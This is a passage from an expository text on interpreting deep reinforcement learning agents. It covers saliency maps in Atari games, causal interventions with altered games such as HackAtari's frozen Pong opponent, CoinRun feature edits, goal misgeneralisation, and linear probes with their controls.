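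Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on a case where they knew the answer. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most probable action, and trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks got random hints. Both kinds of network played equally convincingly, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of the two Breakout agents. The share who judged the agent that relied on hints to be more robust was 48% without maps and 26% with them.

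That is good evidence that a map can find a region the network depends on, but weaker evidence that maps can explain an agent's strategy, where there is no planted answer to check against. People find it hard even to match a map to the play that produced it. In Iyer and colleagues' experiment, 40 participants watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether object maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

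### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues looked at how researchers use these maps and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of 90 papers. In all 46, the researchers treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only 3 claims had further experimental support.

Some of the claims are hard to test. One is that a diver in a submarine game is "misunderstood as an enemy", and another is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. Its proponents put an extra pellet beside a familiar path, and the agent went past without eating it.

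To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{concepts *X*} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation *R*}, resulting in {behaviour *B*}

To use the template, a researcher must specify a representation, *R*, and a behaviour. If the agent has learned *R*, the map should respond predictably when someone changes the part of the game that *R* represents.

They made these changes in the state of the game, using Toybox, a set of Atari games rebuilt so that experimenters can set every variable. Saliency methods change the pixels instead. A blurred or painted-over screen may be one the game could never produce, so the network's response to it may mean little, and a change in pixels needn't change any concept a person would care about. When the experimenter changes the state, the game draws the new screen as usual. The change still has to be chosen well. Mirroring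 a wall of bricks preserves the concept of a gap in the wall, whereas moving the player may alter several relevant things at once.

### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues trained agents with one algorithm, A2C, on two games and applied all three kinds of map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can get above it and destroy many bricks. Saliency maps light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. To test this, the researchers slid the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. The tunnel became dimmer on the maps when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't return.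 The brightness seems to have depended on the tunnel's position. If the agent had learned a general representation of tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. However, the evidence is a set of example maps without statistics, and the researchers didn't measure whether the agent aimed at the moved tunnel.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at the same intervals, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They followed 50 runs of each alteration for 1,000 steps.

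All four alterations changed the total reward, typically because the agent died early. So the agent did depend on the score, as the saliency map indicated. In a deterministic game, an agent that always takes the same route has the same score at the same place, so it can use the score to tell where it is. This would be a shortcut much like the route network's. But the score's brightness on the map hardly changed, even when the agent played much worse. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four alterations. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps, in the cases where the researchers report a value, and −0.10 to −0.02 for perturbation maps.

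The paper's main text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives very small p-values for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little, because even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The map identified something the agent used, but it barely helped predict which changes would harm the agent.

The last case study looked at Amidar's enemies, which seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. This would fit an agent that had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers first measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved the enemies nearer or farther themselves. A negative correlation means nearer enemies were brighter.

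| Kind of map | Correlations in ordinary play, five enemies | Correlations after moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.28 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for all five |

The object row omits a printed value of −0.298. This is probably a misprint for −0.03, because only −0.03 fits the p-value beside it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency. In the perturbation maps, all five correlations had the predicted sign during ordinary play, so anyone who noticed the pattern while watching the maps didn't imagine it. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distances themselves, as drug B's apparent advantage did in the clinic example. Only the enemy that was bright most often still showed a small effect in the predicted direction.

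The researchers conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain its behavior on their own.

### A flaw in the map or in the agent?

When the brightness in a saliency map doesn't follow a tunnel, the agent may have no general representation of tunnels, or it may have one that the map fails to reveal. The case studies can't distinguish between these explanations because they evaluate the agent and the map only against each other.

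Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found independent evidence that saliency maps can be at fault. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, they tested five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks for four games. In one check, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. This happened because their method added up changes in the scores of all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only changes in the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

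Another check began with a completely obscured screen and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels that were brightest in the saliency map. If the map is accurate, the agent's preference for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. When the screen was covered with random noise, maps made of random numbers narrowly beat all the real methods in two of the four games at finding the pixels that favoured the chosen action. When the screen was covered in black, several methods did much better than random maps, but most of them had also used black to make their maps.

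Huber and colleagues also separate two parts of a *Q*-value, how good the situation is and how much better one action is than the others. The displayed score is a clue to the first, which may be why most methods highlight it. A bright score on a saliency map could therefore mean that the agent uses the score to estimate future reward but not to choose a move. In Amidar, researchers had to alter the display to show that the agent's play also depended on the score.

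Saliency maps for image classifiers have similar problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews work in which several methods ranked pixels by importance barely better than chance, and in which changes to the image too small to see altered the map.

Testing on a machine whose workings are fully known would make it easier to tell whether the saliency method or the agent is at fault. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console so that researchers can compute gradients through it, and matched the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't alter it. A modified gradient correctly put all its weight on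 the cannon. The row of zeros for Amidar's moved enemies might likewise result more from how gradients work than from what the agent learned, although nobody has shown that. Maier and colleagues have so far tested only the console, with no learned agent attached.

### Attributing decisions to hidden features

One way to overcome the limits of pixel maps is to examine which of the network's internal features affect its output. In 2020, a group of interpretability researchers did this for an agent trained for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout for each level.

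The researchers worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Let *A*(*x*) be that layer's activations on screen *x*, and let *F* be the rest of the network, which turns them into a value estimate. They gave each activation a share of the estimate by increasing all the activations together from zero to their actual levels and adding up each one's effect along the way:

attribution = *A*(*x*) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇*F*(α*A*(*x*)) dα

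The shares add up to the whole difference between the estimate and its baseline, *F*(*A*(*x*)) − *F*(0). The researchers then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few features and looked at which parts of the screen activated each one most. They found features for coins, saws, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Coins usually raised the value estimate, and hazards usually lowered it.

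The features also explained some mistakes. The value estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent activated the saw feature.

The researchers tested the labels by changing the next layer's weights so that it no longer received a particular feature. If the "saw" feature detects saws, the edited agent should run into saws and otherwise play normally. They ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

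| Agent | Levels lost to saws | To enemies moving left | To enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

These edits are much better evidence than a bright patch, because each one caused the specific failure that the label predicted. The last row also shows a rise in deaths from right-moving enemies, which is unsurprising because enemies can turn round. But the saw feature was only part of how the agent detected saws. When the researchers made saws invisible, the original agent lost 32% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent did with saws visible.

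Of the four claims about representation, the edits support those about information and use. The evidence on classes is mixed. The network had no single feature for enemies, and it grouped right-moving enemies with the agent, although the game treats the two quite differently. A coin feature also does not show that the agent is pursuing coins, because another CoinRun agent ignored the coin when experimenters moved it.

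### Do varied levels make features readable?

The CoinRun researchers suspected they could find object features because the game varied the arrangement of objects. Their *diversity hypothesis* is that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level. An agent that has memorised a few layouts can play them without a general saw detector.

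They trained two agents at each of seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of eight features in each agent made sense. With 100 training levels, the agents completed about 63% of new levels, and the judges found 20% of the features interpretable on average. With 10,000 levels the figures were 97% and 68%, and with 100,000 they were 99% and 84%. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the features picked out irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained.

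The judging was rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge gave a score of 52.5% and the other gave 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once the trend looked clear. The group calls the hypothesis highly unproven.

If it is right, it helps to explain the Breakout result. An agent that usually meets the same wall and digs in the same place is unlikely to learn a general representation of tunnels. It also suggests that rules will be harder to find than objects. CoinRun's layouts vary but its rules stay the same, and features in the later layers mixed objects together in ways the researchers couldn't decipher.

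### Tests since 2025

Atrey and colleagues used one algorithm, so their results might not carry over to others. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) compared four algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents per algorithm. They added up the saliency of each object over 50 screens and tracked its share of the total during training, instead of interpreting individual maps.

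In Breakout, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. If these shares reflect what the agents use, recolouring the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more, and it did. They lost almost all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN agents relied heavily on the bricks.

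The researchers also built versions of Pong with two balls and gave agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Some agents had trained with a second ball that earned nothing. That ball still had some saliency, and these agents sometimes went for it.

These results are more favourable to saliency maps than the earlier case studies, but Beylier and colleagues still say that saliency can't establish what a policy uses without a test of behaviour. They also tested simpler claims than the case studies did. Averaged maps seem to work fairly well for claims about which pixels matter, such as "this agent depends on the bricks". But "this agent aims at tunnels" is a claim about a relation between objects, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that totals for each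 object can hide relations such as distance and speed. Even a claim about a single object can fail, as it did for a Pong agent whose map highlighted the ball although the agent relied on its opponent's paddle.

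## Changing the game and watching the trained agent

An experimenter can test an agent without looking inside it by training it on one game, changing a single feature, and comparing its behaviour with what each hypothesis predicts. Suppose the experimenter moves the key to a different corner of a familiar level. The route network follows its stored route, misses the key and gets stuck at the door, while the other two networks succeed. If the experimenter instead adds a yellow coin in a far corner, only the colour network goes off course. A change can distinguish only between hypotheses that predict different behaviour, so most of the effort goes into choosing the change.

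### Why watching isn't enough

Two agents can behave identically until someone changes their environment. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a DeepMind report by Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), showed this with a T-shaped maze whose floor is either grass or sand. The agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right to collect a pill. In agent A's training mazes, the pill was always on one side when the floor was grass and on the other when it was sand, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side.

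In A's training mazes, both agents turned left for a pill on the left with probability 0.996. Then the experimenters chose the pill's side independently of the floor. B's figure stayed at 0.996, but A's fell to 0.536, about what a coin toss would give. Two formulas explain the difference, where *f* is the kind of floor:

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | *f*, pill left) × P(*f* | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | *f*, pill left) × P(*f*)

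In the ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the first sum has only one term and is close to 1. After the intervention, both floors are equally likely. Agent A goes left on one floor and right on the other, wherever the pill is, so the second sum is about 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The second sum includes a combination of floor and pill position that never occurs in the ordinary mazes, so watching A in those mazes cannot show how it responds to that combination.

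A similar experiment tested where agents keep their memories. A tile at the start of a wide corridor told the agent which way to turn at the end, and the agent could see only the squares next to it. One agent had a memory layer and the other had none, yet both turned correctly at least 97% of the time. After three steps, the experimenters moved each agent to the opposite wall. The agent with a memory layer still turned correctly with probability 0.996. For the other agent, the probability fell to 0.107 after one kind of tile and 0.004 after the other, because it had been walking along the wall on the correct side and using its position to choose the turn. In the key game, an experimenter could likewise move the agent back to its starting square after it collects the key, to test whether it remembers having the key or relies only on its position.

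In the maze, the experimenters knew to suspect the floor because they had built in the correlation themselves. Déletang and colleagues warn that with an unfamiliar agent, finding the feature it relies on can be much harder than showing that it ignores the intended one.

### Breakout, Amidar and CoinRun

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reported an early test of this kind on a video game. Its system learns small rules called schemas. Each predicts that an object will have a certain attribute at the next step, or that a reward will arrive, if certain conditions hold now. The system then plans by working backwards from a reward to actions that would produce it. The researchers trained it on a small version of Breakout and compared it with A3C, a model-free network agent, on variants of the game with the same rules. With the paddle raised a few pixels, the schema system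 averaged 41 points and A3C averaged 0.6. With a wall in the middle of the screen, the schema system scored 35 and A3C scored 10.

Another variant tested whether the agents had learned what causes rewards. During training, six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one, and the bad bricks appeared in random places. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side. An agent that has learned which colours earn points should aim at that side. The schema system did so and averaged 5.8 points, while A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8.

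These results are weaker evidence against neural networks in general than they look. A3C had trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later studies use. The paper gives no score for A3C on the standard game, so readers can't tell how far its performance fell. The wall also makes the game harder, because the player has to aim around it.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which situations count as a fair test. They divide a game's possible states into three sets:

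- *On-policy* states are those the trained agent meets when it plays as usual.
- *Off-policy* states are those it could reach by playing differently.
- *Unreachable* states are valid in the game, but no way of playing leads to them from the start.

An agent that explored enough could memorise the best action for every state in the first two sets without generalising. Only good play in unreachable states would rule this out. The researchers rebuilt Amidar so that they could create such states. In their main example, they filled in one segment of the track before the agent began. This left the agent with slightly less to do, but its reward fell about tenfold.

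Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that an agent can keep its skills in an altered game but pursue the wrong goal. In the CoinRun levels they used for training, the coin was always at the end, so the agent got the same reward whether it was aiming for the coin or the end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but ran to the end of the level, often without collecting the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*. CoinRun's varied layouts didn't prevent the problem, as Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) note in *HackAtari*, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

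### Making the game easier

When an agent does badly on a harder game, the added difficulty may be the reason. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore tested agents mainly on *simplifications*, which they define as changes after which people do at least as well as before. In the key game, for example, an experimenter could remove the wall. If an agent then failed to reach the goal, added difficulty couldn't explain the failure.

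Their tool, HackAtari, makes these changes by overwriting an Atari game's memory while it runs, since the games' source code isn't public. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. In Pong, two cells contain the height of the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found that changing one of them has no effect, because the game overwrites it at the next step, while changing the other moves the paddle. Because the two cells always agree, the researchers had to intervene to find out which one controls the paddle, much as an agent would. HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and now has more than 224 variations of 33 games.

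### The Pong opponent that stops moving

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to score 21 points wins. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the opponent's height is nearly always a good guide to the ball's. An agent could therefore return the ball by watching the opponent.

HackAtari freezes the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, to test whether the agent follows the ball or the opponent. An agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as before, while one that follows the opponent should miss.

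Most of them missed. A deep Q-network (DQN) went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and an agent trained with PPO, another model-free algorithm, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. As a control, Delfosse and colleagues trained their own PPO agents. Those trained on the ordinary game lost to the frozen opponent by about 13 points, but those trained against the frozen opponent won by 18. So the same algorithm can learn to win the altered game.

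Seeing an agent make the specific mistake that a hypothesis predicts is more direct evidence than a low score. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) show one moment when a PPO agent chooses the correct move with the opponent visible, but moves down and misses the ball when the opponent is hidden. This is only one example, and a fuller test would place the opponent at many heights and measure how closely the agent's paddle follows it.

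IMPALA, an agent designed to learn from many copies of a game at once, did not have this weakness. It won by 9 points against the normal opponent and by 6 against the frozen one.

### Fifteen games with human players

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of network agent on 32 variations of 17 games. To check that the changes were simplifications, they also recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or had reported technical problems. This left 128 people, or eight or nine per game. The paper gives 134 in one place, but 128 follows from its account of the exclusions.

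People improved on 13 of the 15 games. The table gives scores before and after the change for seven of them.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
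| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

When every car in Freeway is stationary, the chicken can cross safely, but DQN didn't get it across even once in a typical game.

The study's main measure compares each player only with itself. It is the percentage change in a player's score from the original game to the changed one, after subtracting the score of random play from both. In Pong, random play loses by about 20.6 points. When the opponent was frozen, people went from 5.4 points above that score to 8.4, a rise of 55%, while DQN went from 39.6 points above it to 5.6, a fall of 86%. Their final scores were still close, with people losing by 12 points and DQN by 15. In Space Invaders, DQN lost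 most of its score after the change but still outscored people.

On this measure, IMPALA's performance fell by more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games, and Blüml and colleagues report that the other agents did worse. The scores in the paper's appendix clearly support nine of the ten. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a fall only because the listed score for random play rose from 63 to 90. The 63 looks like an error, since an earlier study that the paper cites put random play at 23.

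The choice of games also affects the count. The researchers selected 15 variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well. This selection is useful for finding faults, but it can't show how often agents fail on simplified games in general. Across all 32 variations, every kind of agent did worse on average, though some agents improved on particular changes. For example, DQN's score roughly quadrupled when some of the enemies in StarGunner stood still.

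The order of play may have exaggerated people's improvement too. Everyone played the altered game last, after about half an hour with the original, and no comparison group kept playing the original instead. Practice could explain some of the smaller gains, such as the one in Breakout, but probably not the doubled score in Freeway.

### Does it help to supply the objects?

These failures may occur because the networks never learned to pick out objects. Researchers can test this by giving agents information about the objects directly, either as *masks*, which are images marking where each object is, or as a list of positions and other properties.

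*Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Lake, 2020) added object masks to the input of Rainbow, the improved DQN that Tsividis and colleagues also tested. The agents played Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Each of the eight masks marked one kind of object, such as floes or edible fish. After the equivalent of a week of continuous play, agents given the screen and the masks averaged 14,277 points, compared with 9,748 for agents given only the screen. The masks made no difference over the first day of play, so they didn't bring the agents any closer to how quickly people learn at the start.

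The masks also helped in scenes unlike anything in training. The researchers surrounded the player with aliens from Space Invaders. Agents with masks raised their estimates of future reward when the aliens appeared in the mask for edible fish, and lowered them when the aliens appeared in the mask for dangerous animals. Agents that saw only the screen reacted badly in both cases. The agents with masks were evidently using class information, but the experimenters had supplied it by sorting the objects into classes.

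A harder scene placed the player on a single floe among crabs. In one version, an extra floe let the player reach land and finish the level. In two others, the extra floe led nowhere and the player was certain to die. Agents with masks barely distinguished the version with an escape route from the other two. Only one of the comparisons was statistically significant, and the difference was small. Although the masks identified each object, the agents mostly failed to recognize when the arrangement of objects made escape possible.

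Blüml and colleagues found a similar pattern across many games. Their object-based agents all trained with PPO, so they could be compared with an ordinary PPO agent. In Boxing, turning the player's boxer red reduced the ordinary agent's score from 99 to −1. Five of the six object-based agents scored about the same as before, and the sixth fell only from 94 to 80. The object-based agents coped less well with changes to how a game worked. All six scored zero in Kangaroo without enemies, and their scores ranged from 0 to 41 in Freeway with the cars stopped. The SCoBots were the sturdiest. Some of them choose actions by working through a tree of simple questions about the objects, and these versions lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

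Dillies and colleagues explain why objects alone aren't enough. A list of objects in Pong contains both the ball's height and the opponent's height, which are nearly always the same, so reward gives an agent little reason to prefer the ball. In the key game, a list that labels each key as a key would remove any need for the colour shortcut, but an agent could still memorise the route. But objects sometimes help more than this argument suggests. Two agents with masks beat the frozen Pong opponent by 12 points.

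Programs designed to find causal rules can also get them wrong. Dillies and colleagues built COMET, which searches a game's memory for equations describing how each object changes. From one recorded game of Pong, it correctly identified the memory cell that sets the ball's speed but, in much the same mistake as the agents made, attributed the opponent's speed to that cell too. This equation was right nearly all the time because the opponent follows the ball, and it was simpler than the true rule. The researchers propose letting COMET change the ball's speed and check whether the rule for the opponent's movement changes directly.

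Some recent agents are described as "causal" in a looser sense. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that learns to divide the screen into objects without labels and to predict how they move. It also scores how much each object should influence its next action. On eight tasks with simulated robots, STICA averaged 11.9 points, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a strong agent that doesn't separate objects. Removing the influence scores made STICA noticeably worse on the two tasks where the researchers tried this. But they say they use "causality" to mean dependence between parts of the network's input, rather than causal inference. Their main experiments measure performance on the training tasks, so they don't show whether STICA would avoid a shortcut like the one in Pong. In principle, it could learn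 to give the opponent's paddle a high influence score.

The schema system passed more of these tests than A3C, even when A3C received information about objects too. That information raised A3C's score with the higher paddle from 0.6 to 11, far below the schema system's 41, and made no real difference when there was a wall. So the schema system's advantage seems to come largely from learning rules and planning with them. But the conditions suited the schema system, because its objects were perfectly detected, its world had no randomness, and the variants kept the rules it had learned.

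### What a failed test can show

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents which fail simplified games haven't learned to choose actions for the right reasons. The key game shows how this inference can go wrong, because the only network that recognises keys can be the only one that fails an easier level. Suppose the agent starts with a key in its inventory and there is none on the floor. The route network follows its usual route, opens the door and reaches the goal. The colour network detects nothing yellow, so it heads for the door and also succeeds. But the key network's flag switches on only when the agent picks up a key, so the agent goes looking for one and never tries the door.

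Unfamiliar inputs can also make a network fail even if it has the right variables. An agent might work out each boxer's position from pixel brightness and then apply good rules about when to punch. If recolouring makes it misjudge the positions, its punches will be wrong too. The results for object-based agents in Boxing fit this explanation, since the performance loss mostly disappeared when the researchers supplied the objects. Recolouring may also change the input differently for people and networks, because the DQN and PPO agents receive the screen in greyscale.

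The Pong test is stronger because every object looks the same as before and only a relation between them changes. But the agent rarely saw the ball far from the opponent's height during training, and a network may respond oddly to any rare combination.

Some simplifications remove the rewards an agent knows how to get. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys and by reaching a young kangaroo at the top of the screen. Without the monkeys, an agent that has only learned to punch can't score. Delfosse and colleagues found that people averaged 12,200 in this version, while PPO agents scored zero even when they had trained on it, presumably because they never got far enough to receive any reward. These scores show that the agents never learned to reach the young kangaroo, but they could still have learned how monkeys, ladders and platforms work.

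People also took a different test from the agents. The agents' weights stayed fixed, while people could learn from their mistakes for the whole 15 minutes. This matters most when a rule changes, because even a player with a perfect model of the original game would at first predict wrongly. People knew a change was coming, because the consent form described a study of how people respond to unknown changes in Atari games. They also had a lifetime of experience with roads, balls and enemies, which Dubey and colleagues found helps a great deal in a new game.

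On the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people's scores fell by more than a third on the study's own measure, though the agents' scores fell much further. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe path that didn't work in the new maze. The second explanation is close to the criticism made of the agents, but nobody would conclude from it that people don't understand mazes.

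High scores after a change need the same caution. On average across the altered games, IMPALA still scored above expert human players. In Freeway, it crossed the road 35 times with the cars stopped, but only 11 times in another version, which seems to stop the cars at the edge of the screen. PPO went from 8 crossings to 39 between the same two versions. IMPALA's 35 crossings are therefore weak evidence that it had learned that stationary cars are harmless.

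## Reading objects and rules from an agent's activations

Altered games test only an agent's behavior. When an agent loses to the frozen Pong opponent, researchers can't tell from its score whether it lacks a record of the ball's position or has one and ignores it. They can look for such a record with a probe.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose one layer of a network computes *d* activations on a given screen, *h*₁ to *h*_*d*. A linear probe multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

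*ŷ* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_*d*​*h*_*d* + *b*

Here *ŷ* is the probe's prediction, such as the ball's height. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples where they know the true value *y*, and do not change the agent's own weights. For a yes-or-no fact, the probe applies σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) to the sum, which turns it into a probability.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its examples, so researchers score it on examples they held out of its training. For a quantity, the usual score is

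*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *ȳ* is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative score.

Consecutive frames of a game are almost identical, so if researchers split the frames at random into training and test sets, the probe trains on near-copies of its test examples. Holding out whole games for testing avoids this.

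### A perfect score that means nothing

Suppose the key in the key game covers 16 yellow pixels, and a probe on the agent's activations predicts "the agent has the key" correctly in 99% of held-out frames. A probe on the raw screen can do even better by counting yellow pixels:

P(has key) = σ(4 − 0.5 × number of yellow pixels)

This gives σ(−4) ≈ 0.02 when the key is on the floor and σ(4) ≈ 0.98 once the agent has it. The raw screen is enough to get the right answer every time, so the 99% is not evidence of what the network has learned.

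Suppose half the levels start with one key and half with two, and the agent only picks up one. The four situations below are equally common.

| Keys at the start | Has the agent picked one up? | Yellow pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 16 |
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | No | 32 |
| 2 | Yes | 16 |

A screen with 16 yellow pixels is now ambiguous. If yellow is the only clue, a probe on the screen can be right at most 75% of the time. It can always be right when there are 0 or 32 yellow pixels, but only half the time when there are 16. If a probe on the activations scored 99%, that would be good evidence that the agent keeps a record of picking up a key.

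### Labels from Atari's memory

To train a probe, researchers need to know the true state of the game in thousands of frames. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, found an easy source of these labels in the 128 bytes of memory that an Atari game uses as it runs. Using commented reconstructions of the games' code, they identified 308 variables in 22 games, including the positions of players, enemies and balls.

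They wanted to compare ways of learning from game frames without rewards, so the networks they probed weren't agents. But one of their controls, an untrained network with random weights, matters for anyone who probes an agent. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a probe finds most cases of a value and produces few false positives.

| What the probe used | Average over games | Small objects, such as balls | Score, clock and lives |
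|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Best network trained without labels | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Network trained on the labels themselves | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Random weights scramble the screen without destroying all the information in it, and a probe can undo some of the scrambling. In Montezuma's Revenge, the untrained network scored 0.68, compared with 0.78 for the best network trained without labels. Without an untrained network as a control, someone who probed an agent for that game and got 0.7 might easily conclude that the agent had learned a great deal.

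Average scores can also be misleading, because a probe may read some variables well and others poorly. In Boxing, a probe on a network trained with one method scored 0.79 for the clock but only 0.04 for the opponent's vertical position.

### Shuffled labels and stronger probes

Another control is to shuffle the labels among the frames and retrain the probe. If the probe still beats chance on held-out frames, something is wrong with the test. This control doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise, because memorising random labels doesn't help the probe predict labels for new frames.

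Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from a language network's activations. They compared this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task its *selectivity*.

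A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's score on the real task is weaker evidence about the language network, because that probe did nearly as well on random labels.

A version for the key game would give each of the 200 training levels a random label. If a probe predicted those labels on new frames from the same levels, it would be recognising the levels, and so could also memorise facts about each one, even from the route network's activations.

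Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes two camps. One prefers minimal probes, so that a probe's success can be attributed to the network. The other prefers the strongest probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information present. The two camps are partly measuring different things. If an agent sees only the current screen, its activations can't contain more information about the game than the screen does. But the network can make that information easier to read, and a simple probe tests whether it has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, recommends simple probes unless there is a good reason for a complex one.

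### When chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed only the network to find out which human concepts it learned to represent, and when.

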